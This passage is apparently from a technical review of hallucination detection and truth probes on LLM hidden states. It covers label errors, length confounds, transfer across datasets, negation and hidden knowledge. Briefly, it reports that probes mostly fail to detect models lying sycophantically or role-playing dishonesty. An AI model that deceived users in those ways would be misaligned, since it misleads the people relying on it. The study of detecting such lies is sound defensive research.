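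A detector that tracks length may thus be picking up real errors, labelling errors or both. Comparing answers of similar length can help separate a detector's performance from the effect of length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does this on a dataset with very uneven responses. For one model, the share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, but within each fifth, length had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the same approach to compare a detector that uses a model's internal states with an external LLM judge. The detector did better in all four length bands, which suggests that length doesn't explain its lead.

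Another method is to remove the part of a correlation that correctness explains. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a confidence score taken from the start of the answer. For Llama on PopQA, the correlation between the score and answer length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02, so nearly all of it was due to wrong answers being longer. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18. This method still needs accurate labels, because it adjusts only for correctness as labelled.

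### What changes when the detector is a trained probe

The size of the drops in *The Illusion of Progress* is weak evidence about trained probes, because none of the detectors it tested learned from labels. The formula for unrelated errors still applies to probes, because it doesn't depend on where the scores come from. The risk of inflation also applies, and training can make it worse. Perplexity depends on length only because of how it is calculated, whereas a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels learns whatever separates accepted responses from rejected ones. If the test labels come from the same rule, learning the rule's mistakes raises the probe's measured performance.

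Hidden states contain enough surface information for this to happen. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random weights, which had learned nothing about language or finance. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.625 on questions about company filings. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), a probe on mathematical reasoning scored 0.81, while a classifier that used only text features, including the number and length of sentences, scored 0.77 to 0.78.

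Random errors in training labels do less damage. Suppose the rule rejects a share *m* of all correct answers and accepts a share *f* of all incorrect ones, regardless of their hidden states. If an answer with hidden state *h* is correct with probability *p*, then:

P(labelled "correct" | h) = f + (1 − m − f)p

This rises with *p* whenever *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, so a probe that learned to predict the labels perfectly would still rank answers by their chance of being correct, though it would need more examples. But when *m* or *f* varies with the hidden state, for example because long answers have a higher *m*, the probe only learns the rule's bias more accurately from more examples.

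Experiments with other trained detectors fit this account. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a dataset of answers to questions with supporting documents, and supplied several sets of training labels with deliberate errors. Label errors that depended on the answer significantly harmed detection, unlike random errors.

*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), by contrast, reports a method for cleaning up reasoning before detection that performed well with labels from ROUGE-L, a learned similarity score and two different graders. Its performance is therefore unlikely to depend on the biases of one grader. The labels could still distort the results, because a detector can also score well under several labelling rules by learning biases that they share.

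Orgad and colleagues largely avoided the bias against long answers, because their order rule doesn't penalise extra words. Gekhman and colleagues chose their correct training examples by exact match but tested the probe on the grader's labels. If the probe had learned to give higher scores to answers worded like the reference, it would have ranked correct paraphrases too low, which would have lowered its test score.

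### Choosing and checking the labels

Researchers can make a favoured detector look better by choosing which labelling rule to use. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each method ranked in the top three across their question-answering tests. A detector based on the lowest token probability did so 12.5% of the time when they averaged over several LLM graders, and 50% of the time when they picked the rule that suited it best. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. They recommend calculating the AUROC separately with each of several graders and averaging the results. Using four graders roughly halved the random variation in the score, but averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share.

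Researchers must also choose how to label refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while *CHORD* (2026), which uses a grader because ROUGE-L labels are noisy, groups them with correct answers. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, so this choice can change almost a fifth of the labels. A detector that mainly recognises refusals would score well if they are labelled as hallucinations and poorly if they are grouped with correct answers.

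With a hand-labelled sample, a researcher can estimate *a* and *b* and reverse the formula:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − a − b)

Wang estimates that 4–6% of the labels in *Confidently Wrong* are wrong, with errors in both directions. If *a* and *b* are both 0.05, correcting for these errors raises the probes' measured range from 0.73–0.79 to 0.76–0.82.

This correction is valid only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. The same sample can test this, by comparing the scores of mislabelled correct answers with those of other correct answers, and doing the same for incorrect ones. The sample has to be random, because selecting answers on which two labelling methods disagree would inflate the estimates of *a* and *b*.

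## What the probe's signal reflects

Even with perfect labels, a high AUROC shows only that something in the hidden states correlates with correctness. It might be a representation of truth, the model's confidence, how much the model has stored about the subject, or a pattern in the wording. These usually occur together, since a model asked about a famous city tends to be familiar with it, confident and right. To find out which of them a probe depends on, researchers have to test it on questions where they don't occur together.

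### Evidence for a truth direction

Much of the evidence that the probe's signal reflects truth comes from experiments on short statements supplied by researchers, rather than on a model's own answers. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) began by looking for hidden states that affect whether a model labels a statement true or false. Their prompt labels a few statements TRUE or FALSE and ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They recorded the hidden states from a version that names Toronto instead, then copied them into the Chicago run to see which ones changed the model's label. Three groups did. One probably represents the city, and another represents the word the model is about to output. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the third stores whether the statement is true.

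They then looked for a direction in these hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. If this direction represents truth in general, it should also separate them on subjects missing from the training data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published accuracies with those of classifiers given only the words of the statements.

| Training statements | Test statements | Words only | Llama 2 13B probe | Llama 2 70B probe |
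|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probe's transfer from numbers to translations is hard to explain without some shared signal for truth, because the wording of one doesn't help classify the other. The transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" gives much less support for such a signal. The words-only classifier gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it learned that the bigger number comes first in a true sentence, and the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model is wrong almost as often.

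### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of their training statements, according to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). A classifier that labels both "Hartford is the capital of Connecticut" and "Hartford is not the capital of Connecticut" as true may be detecting only that the two names are associated.

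Whether a probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and found almost perfect scores from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers, trained the same way, worked well on negated statements too.

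Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one whose sign depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes the result as a plane in which the four kinds of statement (true or false, affirmative or negated) form a rectangle.

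Some simple algebra shows how this could produce the reversal. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose a layer places each statement at the point

(*ta*, *tpb*)

where *a* is the strength of the general signal and *b* the strength of the polarity-sensitive one. Among affirmative statements, the line from the false ones to the true ones has the direction (*a*, *b*). A probe that uses this direction gives a statement the score

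*t*(*a*² + *pb*²)

The probe always classifies affirmative statements correctly. Negated statements score *t*(*a*² − *b*²), so the probe classifies them all correctly if *a* is larger than *b* and all incorrectly if *b* is larger. The results from different layers fit this if the polarity-sensitive signal is stronger in early layers and the general signal is stronger in later ones. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in training, the second coordinates cancel, leaving a direction that works for both.

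Haller and colleagues provide further evidence that the training data is at fault. When they trained and tested probes on negated statements, AUROC was as high as before. The hidden states did separate true negated statements from false ones, but the original classifiers had not learned to do so.

### Transfer between datasets

Orgad and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between datasets, using the models' own answers on ten datasets ranging from trivia and film roles to arithmetic and sentiment. For each test dataset, they chose the token and layer that worked best on it, trained probes at that position on the other datasets, and measured how well each probe transferred.

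For Mistral instruct, the transferred probes rarely did better than a detector that needs no training, the lowest logit among the answer tokens. Most of the probes' scores were above 0.5, which could suggest a shared truth signal, but little was left after the researchers subtracted the detector's score. The exceptions were mostly between similar tasks. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film questions, which all require recalling facts, and among three datasets that require common sense. There was also some unexplained transfer from TriviaQA to arithmetic, but not equally in the other direction.

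Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" truth signals instead of a universal one. Subtracting the logit-based detector's score from the transferred probe's score shows that the probe is seldom worth using, since the logits do as well. The probe and the logits may still contain different information, because two detectors can both score 0.70 while making different mistakes. Combining them and checking whether the score rises would test this more directly.

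The scoring method can also inflate the transfer results. The reported score is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, to allow for a signal that is reversed in another dataset. A probe that ranks 60% of the pairs the wrong way round has an AUROC of 0.40 but is scored as 0.60. Four probes with AUROCs of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 average 0.50, which is no better than guessing, but their adjusted scores would average 0.60.

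Orgad and colleagues treat values above 0.5 as successful transfer, but the adjusted score can never be below 0.5. Someone using the probe on a new task would also need labelled answers from that task to know whether to reverse its predictions. The raw scores are therefore weak evidence for a shared truth signal. These problems don't undermine their negative conclusion, because the adjustment favours the probes, which still rarely beat the logits.

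### Can a general direction exist without transfer?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a general truth direction can exist even when a probe fails to transfer. The probe may miss that direction because it also picks up whatever else separates true from false in its training data.

In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the others, but nearly all of them failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects. A single probe trained on all the data did well on all five domains and both kinds of lying.

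Ying and colleagues take this last result as evidence of a general direction. It shows that one vector can classify all the datasets, but this doesn't require the datasets to share a signal. Suppose true and false statements differ only along the first axis in one dataset and only along the second axis in another. The vector (1, 1) classifies both datasets perfectly by adding two unrelated signals.

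In their steering experiments, pushing the model's hidden states along a direction specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers. Pushing them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance, so the model may not use that direction when it produces an answer.

Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare two probes with weight vectors *u* and *v*. The ordinary cosine of the angle between them treats all dimensions alike, but hidden states vary mostly along a small number of directions. Their version takes this into account by including Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

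similarity = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* × *v*ᵀΣ*v*)

This predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

The difference matters for claims that truth and confidence have separate directions. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that a probe for accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind a model's stated confidence. This suggests that such a probe detects more than the confidence the model will state. However, if the angle is an ordinary one, it is weak evidence of whether the two signals rank answers differently. Stated confidence is also only one kind of confidence. In the same paper's dialogues with Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output moved with the answer that the model kept, as we would expect if it partly tracked the model's commitment to an answer.

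### Balancing out surface cues

A probe may also transfer poorly because it learns cues such as answer length, which differ between datasets. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to make these cues useless. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a small neural network to predict whether the added word was right. An answer's length and style by themselves then can't help predict the target, because the same answer is equally likely to appear with either word.

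They trained on TriviaQA and compared this method with an ordinary correct-or-incorrect probe at the end of the answer. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Method | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
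| Qwen2.5 3B | balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The balanced probes transferred better in five of six cases. But balancing does not remove surface cues as completely as Bhandari and colleagues suggest, because a neural network can combine a cue with the added word. Suppose three-quarters of short answers are correct and three-quarters of long answers are wrong. A probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones is right 75% of the time without any information about truth.

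The two methods also use different tokens, so the added word itself may explain some of the improvement, perhaps by prompting the model to compare the answer with what it has stored. The labels are also a problem because they come from approximate string matching, which counts a request for clarification as incorrect. The models made such requests far more often on PopQA than on TriviaQA.

### Recalling a fact and getting it right

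A model can be wrong about a subject it has seen many times. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses Barack Obama as an example. Text about him often mentions Chicago, and this association can lead a model to write that he studied there, which the paper counts as correct, or that he was born there, which is wrong. (Obama taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but "worked in Chicago" would make the same point.) The paper contrasts this with an obscure person, Brenda Johnston. A model with nothing stored about her may still name "Portland" as her birthplace.

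Cheang and colleagues call the Obama error an *associated hallucination* and the Johnston error an *unassociated hallucination*. They sorted real errors into these two groups as follows:

1. Ask a model to complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates.
2. Label each answer by matching names, using an LLM grader where this fails.
3. Run each sentence again, but block attention to the person's name, so that later tokens can't draw on it.
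4. Measure how much this changes the model's output probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.
5. Call an error associated if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

For Llama 3 8B, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The counts for Mistral 7B were similar, at 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655.

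The researchers then tested how well five detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. Three are probes that use the hidden state at the person's name, the attention to that name, or the hidden state at the last token before the answer. The other two are the answer's probability and the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page.

| Detector | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
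|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, AUROC ranges from 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations but only from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. The page-view result supports this. Page-view counts, which don't use the model at all, score 0.87 on unassociated errors, so a probe could nearly match the Llama results on those errors by recognising famous people.

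The sorting method creates some of this difference. A hallucination counts as associated if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, and as unassociated otherwise. Any detector of dependence on the name will therefore do well on unassociated hallucinations and badly on associated ones. As another check on their conclusion, the researchers corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token. Associated hallucinations again responded like correct answers.

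The probes also use hidden states from before the answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues' best probes use the answer tokens. A model may compute something useful about "Chicago" after writing it, which these tests would miss. Even so, the probes score 0.69 before the answer, well above guessing, so the signal doesn't reflect only recall.

The distinction matters in practice because associated errors are more common for well-known people. They made up about 1% of Llama's errors in the group with the fewest page views and 29% in the group with the most. A detector tested mostly on obscure people will therefore perform worse for users who ask about famous people than its test results suggest.

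Training a model to decline questions has similar limits. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for questions that produced them to only 33%.

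### Signals from the question and from the answer

If a probe at the answer tokens detects recall, its prediction should change when information from the question can't reach the answer. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 models and four question-answering datasets. They blocked attention to the question's main words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and called a case *question-anchored* if the probe's prediction changed and *answer-anchored* if it didn't.

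This definition guarantees that blocking the question has more effect on question-anchored cases, so Luo and colleagues tried two other interventions. In *token patching*, they took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question. The probe's prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases, and swapping random tokens had much less effect. They also ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

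These results are evidence for two sources of information, but an answer-anchored signal isn't necessarily superficial. In Luo and colleagues' example, the model's answer says that Columbia "houses the South Carolina State House". Even without the question, the answer contains enough information to check whether Columbia is the capital.

The findings partly agree with those of Cheang and colleagues. Question-anchored cases involve better-known subjects and more accurate answers, as one would expect if the probe detects recall. But part of the link with accuracy may be a side effect of how these cases are defined. If a probe tends to output "incorrect" whenever information from the question is removed, its output will change mainly for answers it had labelled correct, and those are more often actually correct.

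Cheang and colleagues couldn't have found an answer-anchored signal, because their probes use hidden states from before the answer. Luo and colleagues don't separate associated errors from unassociated ones, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that associated errors are hard to detect.

Swapping the subject can't show whether the probe detects truth or association, because it changes both the truth of the answer and its association with the question. A better test would keep "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" but change "worked in" to "was born in", which makes the claim false. The probe's output should change if it detects truth, but not if it detects association.

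The two sources are useful for detection whatever they represent. Luo and colleagues trained one probe for each kind of case and a third to weight the two. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81. Adjusting the answer's attention to the question raised it to 0.83.

### Unfamiliar wording

Haller and colleagues tested whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording becomes less like a model's training text. They added typos or stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, or rearranged them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. Unlike most transfer studies, they trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in separability can't be due only to testing a probe on text unlike the text it was trained on.

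They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each set of statements was to a model. To check this measure, they compared it with the published training text of the model OLMo. Sets with higher perplexity contained fewer common word sequences from that text, with a correlation of −0.69.

For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements and fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a line through the results, where a more negative slope means AUROC falls faster. The table gives these slopes for a small neural-network probe on those statements and on question-answer pairs from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects.

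| Model | True and false statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

The decline is not universal, since the Gemma slopes are close to zero or even positive. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decline was about as steep on MMLU questions the model answered correctly in an ordinary test as on all the questions. Translation was an exception, lowering AUROC sharply without making the statements measurably less familiar, so perplexity doesn't capture everything that makes a statement hard.

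Haller and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 70B as the least robust model, but the slopes may not support this comparison. They call the slopes standardised, yet a slope standardised in the usual way for one predictor can't be below −1. The slopes probably depend on the scale of perplexity, which each model computes for itself. For example, if two models each lose 10 points of AUROC, but perplexity rises by 40 for one and by 10 for the other, their slopes are −0.25 and −1.

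The results fit the idea that probes depend on the model's recall. A typo in a name could make it harder for a model to retrieve what it has stored about the person, leaving less in the hidden states for any probe to use. But some typos may also remove information a reader needs to identify the person, for example by turning one name into another.

### Following changes through the layers

The probes so far use a hidden state at one point in the computation. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, argue that such a state contains too much about particular words. They use what each layer adds instead. If *h*ₗ is a token's hidden state after layer *l*, the change is

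*d*ₗ = *h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ

An LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences, receives these changes in order for every token and layer and learns to predict whether a proposed answer is correct.

Training used one multiple-choice dataset at a time, and testing used eight others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's accuracy on the other datasets averaged 70.3% across eight training datasets, compared with 64.6% for a linear probe on the middle layer. The method did better on average for every training dataset, though not on every individual test.

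Oddly, the method scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after training on difficult science questions, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. Excluding BoolQ, the method's average advantage after training on the science questions falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

Using the changes between layers probably doesn't remove the influence of wording either. A hidden state is the token's starting vector plus the sum of these changes, so the LSTM loses only the starting vector, and every change still depends on the words. Damirchi and colleagues also trained the same network on ordinary hidden states. This version transferred better than the one trained on changes for one training dataset (83.6% vs. 79.3%), about equally well for another, and worse for a third (69.9% vs. 76.8%). Some of the improvement over the linear probe therefore comes from using many tokens and layers, or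 from using a classifier with 4.8 million parameters.

The method at best indirectly answers Haller and colleagues. Damirchi and colleagues showed that a classifier can transfer better between datasets, but they didn't test the method on typos, translations or rearranged sentences. They also used answers supplied by the datasets, so it is still unknown whether the method works on errors in a model's own writing.

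### Evidence from larger models

Many of these experiments used small models. Orgad and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as did Cheang and colleagues. Bhandari and colleagues used models with 2 or 3 billion. Damirchi and colleagues tested transfer between question-answering datasets on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Marks and Tegmark, Ying and colleagues, Haller and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues all included a model with 70 billion parameters. The results from Luo and colleagues allow a comparison of ordinary answer-token probes across four sizes of Llama 3 models, though the two smallest come from a later release. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

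| Parameters | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 70 billion | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The signal isn't always clearer in larger models. The probe's AUROC rises with model size on TriviaQA but falls on PopQA, perhaps because a very small model gets only easily recognised kinds of question right.

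Probes were also little better at detecting sycophantic lying in larger models. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual, logical and other ordinary statements and tested them on this kind of lying. For the versions of Llama without chat training, AUROC was 0.74 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the chat versions, it was 0.59 at 8 billion and 0.62 at 70 billion. Cheang and colleagues tested models only up to 8 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether the hidden states of a larger model would better distinguish a wrong "Chicago" from a right one.

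## Facts a model encodes but does not state

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to produce it. Of Mistral's 30 answers about the Welsh World Heritage Site, 29 were "Caerleon" and one was the correct "Blaenavon". A test with one response per question would almost always record an error here, and that error wouldn't show which explanation is right. Even the correct answer could be a lucky guess among Welsh towns.

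### Choosing among sampled answers with a probe

To look for stored knowledge behind such errors, Orgad and colleagues scored each of the 30 responses with their error-detection probe at the last answer token and selected the response with the highest score. For the Welsh question, this was the correct answer, "Blaenavon". Another question asked who became famous for extravagant hats after the film *Down Argentina Way*. The model answered "Betty Grable" 27 times and "Carmen Miranda", the correct answer, only once, but "Carmen Miranda" received the highest score.

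The table shows the accuracy of four ways of choosing an answer on TriviaQA.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Random sample | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| Mistral, instruct | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama 3, base | 66% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Llama 3, instruct | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |

The probe beats a majority vote by 4 and 2 points for the two instruct models, but not for the base models. The gain can be much larger on other tasks. On arithmetic, Mistral instruct scored 57% with a majority vote and 70% with the probe, but Llama 3 instruct scored 91% with both.

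Orgad and colleagues also break the results down by how the 30 samples vary. These are the figures for Mistral instruct on TriviaQA.

| What happens in the 30 samples | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct, with some errors | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, but correct at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| A correct and a wrong answer compete | 32% | 50% | 78% |
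| More than 10 different answers, correct at least once | 23% | 38% | 56% |

The paper's text also mentions a large gain on questions where none of the many answers is correct. But no method can pick a correct answer for these questions, and the results table gives 0.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one. The second row is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A majority vote scores 0 there by definition, and any selector that ignores how often an answer appears will do better. For example, choosing at random between the two names "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon" is right half the time. Ignoring frequency also lowers the probe's score by 10 points on the mostly correct questions. The 78% on competing answers is harder to explain this way, because frequency gives little guidance on those questions.

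Later results are less favourable to selecting answers with a probe. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on four factual datasets, using a probe on the hidden state just before the answer. Choosing answers with the probe worked about as well as taking a majority vote, and the probe did not detect wrong answers that a model gave consistently.

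Surface features of the text may also be enough to identify a correct answer. In a small test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe chose among four sampled answers to each question. On the 39 questions with both correct and incorrect samples, it picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it hit the token limit, picked a correct answer 35 times. On a second set of 32 questions, where every answer had a readable format, the probe was right 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, a difference too small to show whether the probe is better.

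### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues turned the idea of stored but unstated facts into a definition. They don't judge one response. They take many possible answers to a question, give each a score, and check whether the correct answers score higher than the incorrect ones:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question, but the study uses one phrasing. K is the same as an AUROC calculated within one question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

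K depends on where the scores come from. An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities. The study's external scores are the probability of the answer, its length-normalised version and P(True). An *internal* score may also use hidden states, and the study uses the output of a linear probe. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

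### The Volvo B58

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores for six answers with Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
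| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correctly ordered pairs, and "Volvo Buses" scores above none. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves two. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores above two. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K* is 1 for the probe and 0 for the other scores.

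The probe succeeds only narrowly here, scoring "Volvo" just 0.015 above "BMW Group". Every score is below 0.5, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both correct answers. This does not affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

K also depends on the correctness labels. In this example, if the grader had rejected "Volvo" as less specific than the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", there would be five pairs. K would then fall to 0 for the answer's probability and rise to 4/5 for P(True), even though the model and all its scores would be the same.

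### The size of the gap

Gekhman and colleagues applied this method to the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions for each. The candidate answers were one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. The reference answer was missing from these candidates for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it. A language model then labelled the candidates.

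The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each question supplied that correct answer and one wrong answer sampled at temperature 2. The training set was limited to such questions because a model's correct answers usually come from questions whose answers it encodes, and its wrong answers from questions whose answers it doesn't. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture might learn to distinguish these two kinds of question instead of correct answers from wrong ones, which wouldn't raise its K.

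The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for all three models on all four relations, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, as in a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma, which implies roughly 49% for Mistral. P(True) was the best external score in every case, and Llama's gap is small because P(True) did especially well for that model.

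The gap in K yields a much smaller gain in accuracy. The next table shows each method's accuracy when it picks one answer from the 1,000 samples.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
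| Probe, with the reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect selection from the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

Selecting answers with the probe raises average accuracy by 2.5 points over greedy decoding and by 1.7 points over a majority vote. Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains the least accuracy, one point over greedy decoding. K averages over all pairs, most of which don't involve the top-ranked answer, so a large gap in K doesn't necessarily change which answer ranks first. A relative gap can also be large because the external scores are poor, even if the probe isn't especially good.

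### Correct answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used the added reference answers to check whether the models could still recognise a correct answer in these cases. They report two figures with different conditions:

- For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate although the model hadn't generated it once in 1,000 attempts.
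- For 7.2%, no correct answer appeared in any wording, the reference answer's probability was below 0.01, and K* was 1.

The probability condition adds little. An answer with a probability of 1% has only about a 0.004% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples.

These cases account for the increase from 23.7% to 32.0% in the table. The higher figure estimates the accuracy of choosing with this probe if the model generated the missing answers itself. The researchers had to supply those answers, so no one could reach that accuracy by sampling more and choosing with the probe.

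The way the probe was trained might inflate these figures. Its correct training examples all matched a reference answer exactly, while its wrong examples came from sampling at a high temperature. The probe could have learned to give higher scores to names formatted as they are in the dataset, and every added answer is formatted that way. To test for this, one could add reference answers from other questions, such as the names of other people's spouses, and count how often the probe ranks those first.

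### Does a higher K show hidden knowledge?

The probe has an advantage over P(True) because it is trained on 4,000 labelled answers, while P(True) uses a single prompt without examples. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same labels but given only output probabilities.

To keep the training data from revealing the test answers, Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that appeared in both the training and test sets. For relations such as marriage, they also removed people who would appear as the subject in one set and the answer in the other. The probe can therefore learn from the labels how correctness tends to show in a hidden state, but not whom a particular person married. It also performed nearly as well when trained on half as many questions. This is good evidence that the probe didn't supply the facts itself, but the comparison with P(True) is still uneven.

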